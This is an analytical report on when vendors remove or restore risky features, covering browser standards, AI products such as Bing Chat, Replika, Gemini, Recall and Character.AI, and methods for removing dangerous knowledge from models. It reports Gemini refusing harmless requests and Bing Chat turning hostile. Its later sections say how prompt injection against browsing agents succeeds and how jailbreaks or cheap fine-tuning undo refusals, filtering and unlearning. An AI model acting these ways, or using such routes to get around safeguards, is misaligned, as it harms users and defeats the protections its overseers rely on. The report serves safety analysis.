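The browser study shows that how often people use a feature can be a poor guide to *V*. Almost 70% of the 10,000 most popular sites used the canvas standard, which lets a page draw images, but no site broke in the tests without it. Sites can use it to identify visitors' browsers, which doesn't benefit the visitor. Usage can also understate *V*, as it did for XSLT, which appeared in only about 0.02% of page loads.

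The cost of removing a feature is the sum of what each person loses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two features each account for 200 page loads a day, so usage statistics would show no difference between them. One decorates the pages of 200 strangers, who would each pay a cent to keep it, so losing it costs $2 a day. The other opens case records for ten social workers, who would each lose $300 of work a day, or $3,000 in total.

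When removing a feature hurts only a few people, an exemption can preserve most of the feature's value. Snyder and colleagues did this for YouTube by allowing it the three standards it needed and blocking the others. All of these standards stayed blocked for unknown sites. Exemptions work best when the people who need the feature are easy to identify and attackers can't use the same exemption.

Web browsing in an AI agent is different because so many tasks depend on it. Only one of the 69 tools in Shavit's tests fetched web pages, but it accounted for 12 of the 73 harmless actions that the strictest version flagged. It was also the only reading tool that Shavit could not safely exempt, because exempting it raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8%.

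Browsing therefore makes both *A* and *V* large. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which include reading web pages and posting messages, 92% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. The risk also grows with the freedom that makes an agent useful. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, adaptive attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% of the time when the request spelled everything out. But writing such detailed requests requires users to do much of the agent's work themselves.

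## Pressure to bring features back

The few people who depend heavily on a feature barely affect its usage statistics, but they are the most likely to complain when it disappears. Vendors have often responded by bringing the feature back, sometimes within days.

### Who asks and who stays silent

Paying customers have the most influence because they can cancel. Developers and small businesses also press hard if their own products depend on the feature, like the firm that sent its customers macro-enabled Word reports. A vendor's sales staff have similar reasons to want a feature back, though their arguments rarely become public. When Microsoft withdrew Recall, a Windows feature that keeps a searchable record of everything on the screen, it lost one of the main selling points of a new line of PCs.

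Investors usually want growth, but they can also make a vendor more cautious. In October 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI told a bankruptcy court that lawsuits and regulators had put investors off, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026).

The people protected by removing a feature seldom argue against restoring it, because they don't know the removal protects them. Programmers can't tell that an attacker would have stolen their code if GitHub's Copilot Chat still showed images, but those who miss the images notice every day. A vendor that relies on customer feedback will therefore hear much more about a removal's drawbacks than about the harm it prevents.

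This changes once a feature has harmed identifiable people. Parents have sued Character.AI over their children's deaths, and the BBC complained to Apple about false headlines under its name. Regulators and campaigners can also speak for people who don't know they are at risk, as Eva Galperin did when Microsoft rolled back its macro block.

### What came back, and how soon

A vendor can restore a feature unchanged, which brings back the original danger, or with new limits. The table draws mainly on the companies' own announcements. It includes only features that returned, so it can't show how often vendors reverse a removal.

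| Feature | Removed or limited | Returned | Gap | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office macros in files from the internet | June 6, 2022 | Early July 2022 | About a month | Nothing, but Microsoft resumed the block on July 27 |
| Replika's erotic roleplay | Early February 2023 | March 24, 2023 | About 7 weeks | Only accounts opened before February 1, 2023, could have it |
| Long conversations in Bing Chat | February 17, 2023 | In steps from February 21, 2023 | 4 days to the first increase | A higher limit, which reached four times the original by March 25 |
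| Browse with Bing in ChatGPT | July 3, 2023 | September 27, 2023 | 86 days | ChatGPT obeyed websites' robots.txt files |
| Gemini's images of people | February 22, 2024 | From August 28, 2024 | 188 days | A new image model and a ban on some kinds of picture |
| Microsoft Recall | June 13, 2024 | November 22, 2024, for testers; April 25, 2025, for the public | 162 and 316 days | Off by default, with encryption and a sign-in check |
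| Apple's summaries of news alerts | January 27, 2025 | September 15, 2025 | 231 days | Users choose whether to have them and see a warning |

The features that returned within two months came back with few or no new safeguards. Those that vendors rebuilt took three to ten months to return. Browsers restored SharedArrayBuffer only for isolated pages, and most took even longer to do so.

### Bing Chat's conversation limits

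Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In long conversations it could become hostile or emotional, and it told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explains that very long sessions could confuse the model. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so starting a new conversation removes whatever confused it.

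Microsoft justified the limit by saying that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But five turns is ten messages, so the limit would also have cut short conversations of 11 to 49 messages, which the 1% figure doesn't count.

The next Tuesday, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* thanked users for their "passionate" feedback and announced a test of settings for choosing a more precise or more creative tone. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) records further increases, to 15 turns per session and then, by March 25, to 20 per session and 200 per day. A Microsoft vice president said the company had tested the last increase before introducing it, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases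 Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

Raising a limit in steps lets a vendor stop when problems appear. This suited Bing Chat because a strange reply is easy to notice and usually does little harm. It would work less well for a feature that can leak data, since attackers may wait until the limit is high enough to be useful to them, and victims may never notice the theft.

### Replika

Replika is a companion chatbot made by Luka. Users design an avatar, name it and choose whether it should be a friend, partner, spouse or mentor. A paid subscription unlocked sexual conversation. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said only a small portion of people used Replika as an "adult toy", according to Business Insider (2023). But giovanh (2023), a blogger, cites Kuyda as saying that most subscribers had a romantic relationship with their chatbot. Both could be true, in which case a feature Luka considered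 marginal was part of something most of its paying customers valued.

Luka had good reasons to act. Some users had complained that their chatbots made unwanted sexual advances and became aggressive. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, saying the service put children and emotionally vulnerable people at risk and did not check users' ages. Luka has not said how much the order influenced its decision.

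Around the same time, Replika's chatbots began refusing sexual conversation, without any warning to users from Luka. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes Travis Butterworth, who had spent three years with a chatbot named Lily Rose and considered himself married to her. One day the chatbot began turning him down. On February 12 Kuyda wrote that the new filters were "here to stay" and necessary to keep Replika safe for everyone.

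Many users reacted as if they had lost a partner. The Decoder quotes a post by one user who said that Replika had taught them to be vulnerable again and that its maker had then destroyed this, with a "profound negative impact" on their mental health. Some found that the filter also interrupted affectionate, non-sexual conversations. The OECD's *Emotional Harm After Replika AI Chatbot Removes Intimate Features* (2023) lists the removal itself as an incident in which an AI system caused harm.

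In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that the update made users feel that their companion had become someone else. The more strongly users felt this, the more they mourned and the less they valued the new version. In further work, users said they felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing other products they owned.

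These findings suggest that users minded losing a familiar personality at least as much as losing sexual content. A narrower filter that left ordinary affection alone, or some warning, might have hurt them less. But the people who post about Replika or answer surveys about it are probably more attached to it than most users. The research also doesn't measure how many people the removal spared from unwanted advances, so it can't show whether Luka was wrong to act.

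On March 24, Luka partly reversed the decision. Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reports that anyone who had joined before February 1, 2023, could switch back to the earlier version of their chatbot. Kuyda wrote that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful" and that users' stories shared the complaint that their Replika's personality was gone.

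What Luka restored is less clear than most headlines suggested. Vice reported that erotic roleplay was back for these users. Business Insider at first reported the same, but published a correction on March 30 after the company said it would not support any erotic content. Luka may have meant that it would not develop erotic content for the current version, while letting earlier customers use a version that still allowed it.

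Restoring the feature only for existing customers made sense as a way to repair the damage, because only they had lost anything. New customers would not build a relationship around a feature that might disappear. But the cutoff date was a poor safety measure. The Italian regulator had complained that Luka didn't know which users were children, and the date someone opened an account doesn't reveal their age. A child who had joined in January could apparently switch back, while an adult who joined in March could not. In 2025 the regulator fined Luka €5 million, partly for the lack of age checks it had found in 2023.

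### Gemini, Recall and Apple's news summaries

Google's Gemini assistant began generating images in February 2024. Users soon found that it added ethnic diversity to images where this made no sense, for example by drawing Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War. Google stopped it from drawing people but let it continue with other subjects. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where it shouldn't, and that the model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

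Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, hoped to restore the feature within a couple of weeks, but it took six months. Google gave it first to paying customers, using a new image model that would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. The original problem had been historical accuracy, but these limits also addressed fake pictures of real people. Removing the feature gave Google time for a larger redesign than it had apparently planned.

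Microsoft withdrew Recall five days before it was due to reach customers. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can search for anything they have seen on their screen. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, examined an early version and found that it stored the text from these screenshots in a database that malware could easily copy. An attacker with access to the computer could have read months of the user's messages and bank details.

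When Recall returned, users had to turn it on themselves and confirm their identity with their face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Microsoft encrypted the screenshots, tried to filter out passwords and card numbers, and let people uninstall the feature. Nobody had yet grown used to Recall, so the delay caused customers little trouble. That probably made it easier for Microsoft to spend ten months on the redesign than it would have been after a launch.

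Recall still records people who never agreed to it. If someone sends a private message to a friend who uses Recall, the friend's computer may keep a picture of the message. This worried the makers of the messaging app Signal, so in May 2025 they blocked Recall from capturing the Windows version of the app.

Apple's AI notification summaries also affected people who had no say in the feature. It shortened groups of iPhone notifications, and in December 2024 one summary of BBC News alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025 but kept them for other apps. That September, iOS 26 restored the news and entertainment summaries for users who opted in, with a warning on the setup screen that a summary may change a headline's meaning.

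The warning makes it fairly clear that Apple had not solved the problem. Readers who choose the summaries accept the risk of being misled, but the BBC can't stop Apple from rewriting its headlines, and neither can the person a false headline is about. For them, the new version is safer only if fewer people use it or Apple's model makes fewer mistakes. Apple published no error rates for them to check.

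### Character.AI, a removal that lasted

Character.AI lets people chat with AI versions of fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, became obsessed with one of the chatbots and died by suicide. His mother sued the company in October 2024. The company restricted sexual conversations with minors the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. More lawsuits followed.

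A year later, on October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by November 25. Fortune (2025) reports that in the meantime it limited these users to two hours of chat a day, with plans to lower the limit in stages, and introduced a system for estimating users' ages. Users under 18 could still make videos and stories with the characters. The Kentucky Attorney General stresses in a complaint that this was not a complete ban.

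Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, told TIME that the lawsuits had nothing to do with the timing. He cited research suggesting that long-term chatbot use might be unhealthy or was not fully understood. He also said he was "pretty sure" the company would bring the chats back once the technology allowed better safeguards. The legal group Tech Justice Law Project (2025) called the decision a good first step that the company should have taken before launching the product. It complained that the company had not explained how it would check ages or considered how the sudden loss might affect young people.

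Unlike Replika's users, Character.AI's had almost four weeks' notice, but many were still distressed. In WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*, a 13-year-old said she was losing the memories she had with the bots, and another teenager reported crying for days. Some had used the chatbots for comfort when they felt they couldn't talk to friends or a therapist. Nobody seems to have measured how these teenagers fared afterwards, or how many moved to another chatbot, as Anand feared they would.

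The chats have not returned. The usual pressure to restore a feature was probably weak, since teenagers have little money and cannot vote, while bereaved parents and state governments opposed bringing the chats back. Kentucky still sued the company in January 2026, after the removal.

### What caused the bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, less than a year after the removal. The available figures don't support the conclusion that the company went bankrupt because it protected children.

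In late 2025 the company had about 20 million monthly users, of whom around 10% were under 18, according to eWeek. Its total revenue in August 2026 was $5.3 million, and it was losing $8–9 million a month. If under-18s had still made up 10% of users and had brought in as much per person as adults, they would have added about $0.6 million a month. Self-declared ages probably understate the share of users under 18, but even if that share had been a third, the same calculation gives less than $2.7 million a month. The company would also have had to pay for the computing behind their chats.

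Those computing costs were the larger problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from the chief executive's sworn declaration, as reported by 404 Media. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million, about $7 million a month, which was still more than its total revenue. Salaries and benefits cost about another $2.5 million a month.

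Revenue also grew after the removal. Rijo reports that monthly subscription revenue rose from $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026, and monthly advertising revenue from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million. Revenue might have grown faster if teenagers could still chat, but the removal did not make it collapse.

The number of users is harder to interpret. The bankruptcy declaration gives about 12 million monthly users, 40% fewer than eWeek's figure for late 2025. This drop is much larger than the share of users who said they were under 18, so either many teenagers had registered as adults and were caught by the new age checks, or adults left too. The two figures may also count users differently. Data from DemandSage, which compiles web statistics, shows website visits rising from 185.5 million in October 2025 to 194.4 million in January 2026, with only a small dip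 in November. DemandSage is a weak source and its figures exclude the mobile app, but they show no sudden loss when the feature was removed.

Young users may have mattered to Character.AI out of proportion to their number. Sherwood News reports that the company's younger users visited 26 times a month on average and stayed for 18 minutes, which would have made them valuable to advertisers. Business Ghana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* reports that Anand told TechCrunch the company had already lost much of its under-18 audience because of earlier protections for teenagers. If so, the safety measures together had a larger effect than the final removal alone, but nobody has published figures for the combined effect.

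Adults had their own reasons to leave. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes widespread anger over advertisements, usage limits, guardrails and a smaller choice of models. Some of these changes were meant to cut costs or raise money. Competition probably also played a part. DemandSage puts the peak of 28 million monthly users in mid-2024, before the removal, and attributes the decline to cheaper and more capable chatbots. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that the market was growing, with companion apps earning $150 million on mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier.

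The company blames its bankruptcy on "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company's more specific court filings describe legal costs as a contributing factor but the business as unsustainable even without them. A bankrupt company has some reason to emphasize causes other than harm to children, but the published costs and revenue support this account. Lawsuits and regulation made it harder to raise the money that other loss-making AI companies depend on. Ending teenage chat may have cost the company some revenue, but nothing published shows that it caused the bankruptcy.

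The sale could make the removal harder to reverse. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the buyer as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which bid over $32 million and plans to keep the service running. The buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

Dozens of state attorneys general have also asked for conditions on any sale, including effective age checks. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, reports that the attorneys general counted 2.1 million American accounts whose owners said they were under 18, and suspected that the company had labeled many other children's data as adult data. A new owner could still try to win teenagers back, but it would start without their old chats and with regulators watching.

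### Waymo's freeway rides

Character.AI's managers decided when to end chat for teenagers and could have reversed the decision themselves, but Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, needs a regulator's permission to restore its freeway service in California. On November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that one had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

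The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars still run on ordinary streets, so Waymo removed one ability rather than the whole service. A software fault that leads a car into roadworks near San Francisco could do the same in Phoenix, so it made sense to pause freeway rides in every city.

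This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year over safety problems. After the first, the company evidently judged the cars ready to return, and the regulator later disagreed. The first return wasn't necessarily reckless, since the new incidents may have had a different cause, but Waymo's evidence does not seem to have been good enough to rule out the new incidents.

Such evidence is hard to get because serious failures are rare. Suppose a car wrongly enters a construction zone once in every 2 million freeway miles (an invented figure), and engineers think they have fixed the fault. Even if the fix did nothing, there is a 37% chance that the cars would drive the next 2 million miles without an incident. That chance falls to 5% after about 6 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that incidents have become ten times rarer, Waymo would need about 60 million miles without one.

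The removal also makes those miles harder to collect. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reports that the order bans driverless testing on California freeways as well as passenger rides. Waymo is still testing with trained specialists in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). A specialist can take over before a mistake becomes dangerous, but then Waymo has to work out what the car would have done next. Engineers can also simulate thousands of construction zones or build imitations on a test track, but these versions may leave out whatever confuses the cars on a real road.

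Waymo says its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that is also true on freeways, a long pause to wait for certainty could lead to more injuries overall, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. But an average over all kinds of road may hide a weakness at freeway roadworks, where the people in danger are workers a few feet from fast traffic. It might be sensible for Waymo to return first to freeways with no planned roadworks, provided it gets reliable warning of closures.

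### Erosion of safety or correction of a mistake

A vendor may restore a feature because it has let commercial pressure override safety, or because the original removal was too broad. Outsiders find it hard to tell which, since vendors tend to cite customer feedback in both cases, and a feature that customers will pay for may also do them good.

Of these cases, Replika comes closest to a company weakening a safety measure for commercial reasons. Luka said the filters were necessary for everyone's safety, but six weeks later it let existing customers opt out of them, without announcing any protection for children among them. But the removal had also hurt people, and Luka had reasons beyond revenue to help them. It could have helped them more safely by restoring the old personality first and sexual content only after an age check.

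Bing Chat fits the other explanation better. Microsoft hurriedly limited conversations to five turns, and within five weeks it decided that 20 were acceptable. The early limit was reasonable when nobody knew how long a conversation could safely be, and keeping it would have cut off many useful conversations.

Neither explanation fits Recall or Gemini. Microsoft and Google removed roughly the part that had gone wrong, took months to rebuild it, and brought it back with limits that addressed the problem. Both had strong commercial reasons to restore the features sooner, so the long delays are some evidence that safety or reputation mattered more. Journalists and researchers were also watching both companies closely. A vendor that restores a little-known feature faces less scrutiny, and such cases are unlikely to appear in a table of public announcements.

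Apple's news summaries are harder to judge. Apple turned them off for all news apps, which was a broad step because most summaries were presumably accurate, and letting readers choose is a fair compromise. But without error rates, nobody outside Apple can tell whether the summaries improved or the company decided that a warning was enough. Microsoft was more open about Recall. In September 2024, two months before testers received the new version, it published a description of how the redesigned feature protected people's data, which gave outside researchers specific claims to check.

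## Removing dangerous knowledge from the model itself

Microsoft could withdraw Recall because it was a separate component, and Windows worked without it. A language model's knowledge, however, is spread across billions of parameters, numbers that training adjusts slightly with each passage of text. The same parameters contribute to answers about cooking, grammar and viruses, so nobody can find the parameters for virology in an ordinary model and delete only those.

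The same knowledge can have both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help people create vaccines or design deadly pathogens. A vaccine researcher has no safer substitute for knowing how viruses infect cells, whereas website owners could replace Flash with something safer.

### Why refusal training is not removal

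Vendors usually handle dangerous questions with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline them but leaves the knowledge in the model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, explain that people can get around refusals with jailbreaks (prompts written for that purpose) or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of text). *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) argues that developers should treat limiting what a model can do as a separate goal from making it behave well.

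A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can add classifiers, separate programs that check questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. People sometimes get past the classifiers too, but the vendor can keep improving them. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, users can leave out the classifiers and fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and the developer can't recall the copies. Much of the research on removing knowledge is therefore about open-weight models.

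Developers have three main methods. They can filter the knowledge out of the training data, try to erase it after training (unlearning), or confine it to one part of the network and delete that part.

### Filtering the training data

To filter training data, a developer chooses a topic the model should not learn, writes software to find documents about it, deletes them and trains a model from scratch on the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology relevant to biological weapons. Most of them worked at the research group EleutherAI or the UK government's AI Security Institute. They used fairly harmless information as a proxy, because whether a model knows it indicates whether the model is likely to know more dangerous things.

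The researchers had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents, then used software to flag any training document containing at least two of them. The strict filter deleted all the flagged documents, about 8.4% of the total. A milder version, used only in the last stage of training, sent flagged documents to a small classifier that could distinguish ordinary biology from dangerous biology. The classifier cleared almost half of them and used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

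O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens, and gave them a multiple-choice test about biological threats. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version that never showed the model the options side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking, a method applied after training, reduced scores slightly more. Unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, did not decline overall.

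When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training. But 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of the text in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing.

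Suitable text may be much harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the test and its collection of documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues add that some people lack the skill to fine-tune a model. Filtering is therefore more likely to stop a novice than a well-funded group with its own biologists.

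Filtering also does little when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues created 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract with the answer, the filtered models did well, because they could still read and use facts they hadn't learned. An assistant with web search could look up some of what the filter had removed, although the person using it could do the same. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied text, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

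Filtering seems to work better on facts than on behavior. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model can be toxic without precise knowledge, whereas it learns specialized scientific facts from a small share of its training documents. They tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

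### Finer filters and biology models

An otherwise harmless document can contain a few dangerous sentences, and deleting the whole document discards the harmless text too. Rathi (Anthropic and Stanford) and Radford (an independent researcher) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous topic because they could not afford to train models large enough to learn dangerous skills.

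After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents deleted instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered model, which eased a concern that a model must understand a topic to recognize when to refuse.

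The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger. But Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, warn that larger models also learn more from fewer examples, so a few documents that a filter misses could matter more. The experiments described here used models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, so they don't show which effect would be stronger in a frontier model.

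Developers have already removed many viruses from the training data of some specialized biology models, including Evo 2, which works with genomes, and ESM3-open, which works with proteins. Maiwald and colleagues tested how durable this protection is by training protein models, with up to 3 billion parameters, without viral proteins. The filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left them about as good at others, and the gap widened as the models grew.

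However, fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model. The original loss was also uneven. In one version of the largest model, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about three-quarters of the decline in predicting viral sequences. An average can therefore make a filter look effective even for viruses where it barely reduces the model's performance.

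### Unlearning after training

Filtering has to happen before training, and retraining a frontier model is extremely expensive. Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects examples of text the model should forget and text it should still handle well, then trains the model further to disrupt its performance on the first set while preserving it on the second. A common method called RMU pushes the model's internal representation of the unwanted text toward a random pattern, so the model can no longer use it well.

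Unlearned knowledge often comes back. Researchers have recovered it with brief fine-tuning and sometimes just by rephrasing the question. Even unrelated training can restore it. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't bring back anything the filter had kept out. A company that adapts an unlearned model to its own documents could therefore restore dangerous knowledge without meaning to.

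One explanation, from earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues quote, is that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them intact. A model can therefore fail a test of dangerous knowledge and still have most of what it would need to pass, so a developer has to try to recover the knowledge before concluding that it is gone.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports more durable results from suppressing knowledge while the model was still learning. The researchers first filtered out the documents with the most medical content. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion parameters. Error means how badly a model predicts the correct answers, compared with an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much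 medical text it took to bring a model back to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | Added error, medicine | Added error, biology | Text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

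Suppression during training took about 20 times as much text to undo as filtering alone, and it did roughly half as much damage to the model's biology knowledge as RMU. But undoing it took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the model's training data, so it would still be easy for anyone with a collection of medical papers.

These amounts are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in "Deep Ignorance", partly because the models were smaller and the tests differed. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked models questions about biological threats. A claim that a model resists a certain amount of fine-tuning therefore means little unless it specifies the test used.

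### Parts of a network that can be deleted

The third method confines dangerous knowledge to one part of the model, so that a developer can remove it almost like a product feature. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an early test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers chose 20 words and word fragments related to virology and directed what the model learned from them into a small group of units. After they removed those units and retrained the model on some virology text, its error rose by 0.182 on text related to biological threats and by only 0.032 on ordinary educational web pages.

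Shilov and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, improved the method. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted topic.
2. When the model reads text labeled as unwanted, training changes only the reserved part.
3. When it reads text labeled as harmless, the training software switches the reserved part off, so the model learns to work without it.
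4. When it reads unlabeled text, the whole network takes part as usual.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The fourth step makes the method more tolerant of labeling mistakes than a filter. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it. With this method, the reserved part of the model already specializes in the topic, so it tends to absorb most of what the model learns from the missed document, and the developer later deletes that part.

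Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing biology from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. For a given level of general knowledge, the method removed more biology than either of two filters, one that deleted only biology articles and a stricter one that also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Undoing the removal took 92 million tokens of biology text for both the method and the stricter filter, compared with 13 million for RMU. However, the model needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same level of general knowledge.

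### What biologists and security researchers lose

Filters delete a lot of harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the filter in "Deep Ignorance" caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. If that held for the whole collection, the strict filter deleted nearly 5% of all training documents even though they were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues found no harm to the model in their tests but acknowledge that standard tests may miss some effects. For example, school and college biology questions would not reveal that a model had become worse at advising a virologist.

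Removing one subject can also weaken a model's knowledge of related subjects. Every method in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison was meant to remove only medicine, but all of them also made the model worse at biology. People who study viruses are affected more directly. In Maiwald and colleagues' tests, increasing model size made unfiltered models much better at predicting how a mutation affects a viral protein, but filtered models improved only 36% as much. Such predictions might help someone make a virus more dangerous, but they might also help vaccine designers prepare for new variants.

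Removing knowledge useful for hacking is probably harder. People use the same understanding of a software flaw to fix it or exploit it. Finding flaws depends largely on the ability to read code, which a model learns from a large share of its training data. A filter strict enough to remove that ability would probably ruin the model as a programming assistant. Deleting only descriptions of known attacks would do less damage, but a capable model might still find new flaws by itself.

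The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering training data is effective against some unwanted abilities but warns of high costs, filtering errors and reduced data quality. Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering. In 2025, however, O'Brien and colleagues found that the developers who mentioned it had not given precise details of what they removed or how much. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail about one current model, describing the deletion of sexual content and personal information and leaving filters for individual harms to future work. Without details of what was removed, a biologist who gets a poor answer can't tell whether a filter caused it or the model was never good at the subject.

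### Access for vetted users

A vendor can limit dangerous knowledge to people it has checked instead of removing it for everyone. Anthropic already does this with Claude Mythos 5.1, which relaxes some of the blocks that apply in the public version. This is quick to set up because the vendor only has to change the blocks. However, the public version may still contain the knowledge, and a jailbreak could expose it.

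O'Brien and colleagues suggest a use for filtering's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given to read, as it did with the abstracts in their test. A vendor could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a specialized database containing the missing facts only when a trusted person is using it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a way to give each kind of dangerous knowledge its own module inside the model. The vendor can then switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Training a separate filtered model for each group of users would have a similar effect, but the researchers consider that prohibitively expensive for frontier models, and this method needs only one training run. AE Studio, which did the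 research with Anthropic, calls the work preliminary but reports that a single model could approximate several separately filtered ones at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

Switching a module off protects the public only while the vendor controls the model. A thief who copied all the parameters would get every module, and a developer who wanted to release the model openly would have to delete the sensitive ones first. Models that reason better may be able to work out missing facts from what they still know, which would weaken filtering as well.

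Vetting users also has drawbacks. A large drug company can easily prove who it is and why it needs virology knowledge. A student or an independent security researcher may find that much harder, even though independent researchers discovered many of the data leaks in AI assistants. Vetting that is too strict denies these people a useful tool, while vetting that is too lenient admits any attacker with a convincing application or a stolen account.

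### Withholding the whole model

The most extreme way to keep dangerous knowledge from the public is not to release the model. The developer then doesn't have to find the knowledge or separate it from the rest of what the model knows, but people outside the company also lose all the model's useful abilities.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing to hold it back. The essay disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Anthropic was therefore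 waiting for a better way to block dangerous uses of the models' knowledge, not to remove it.

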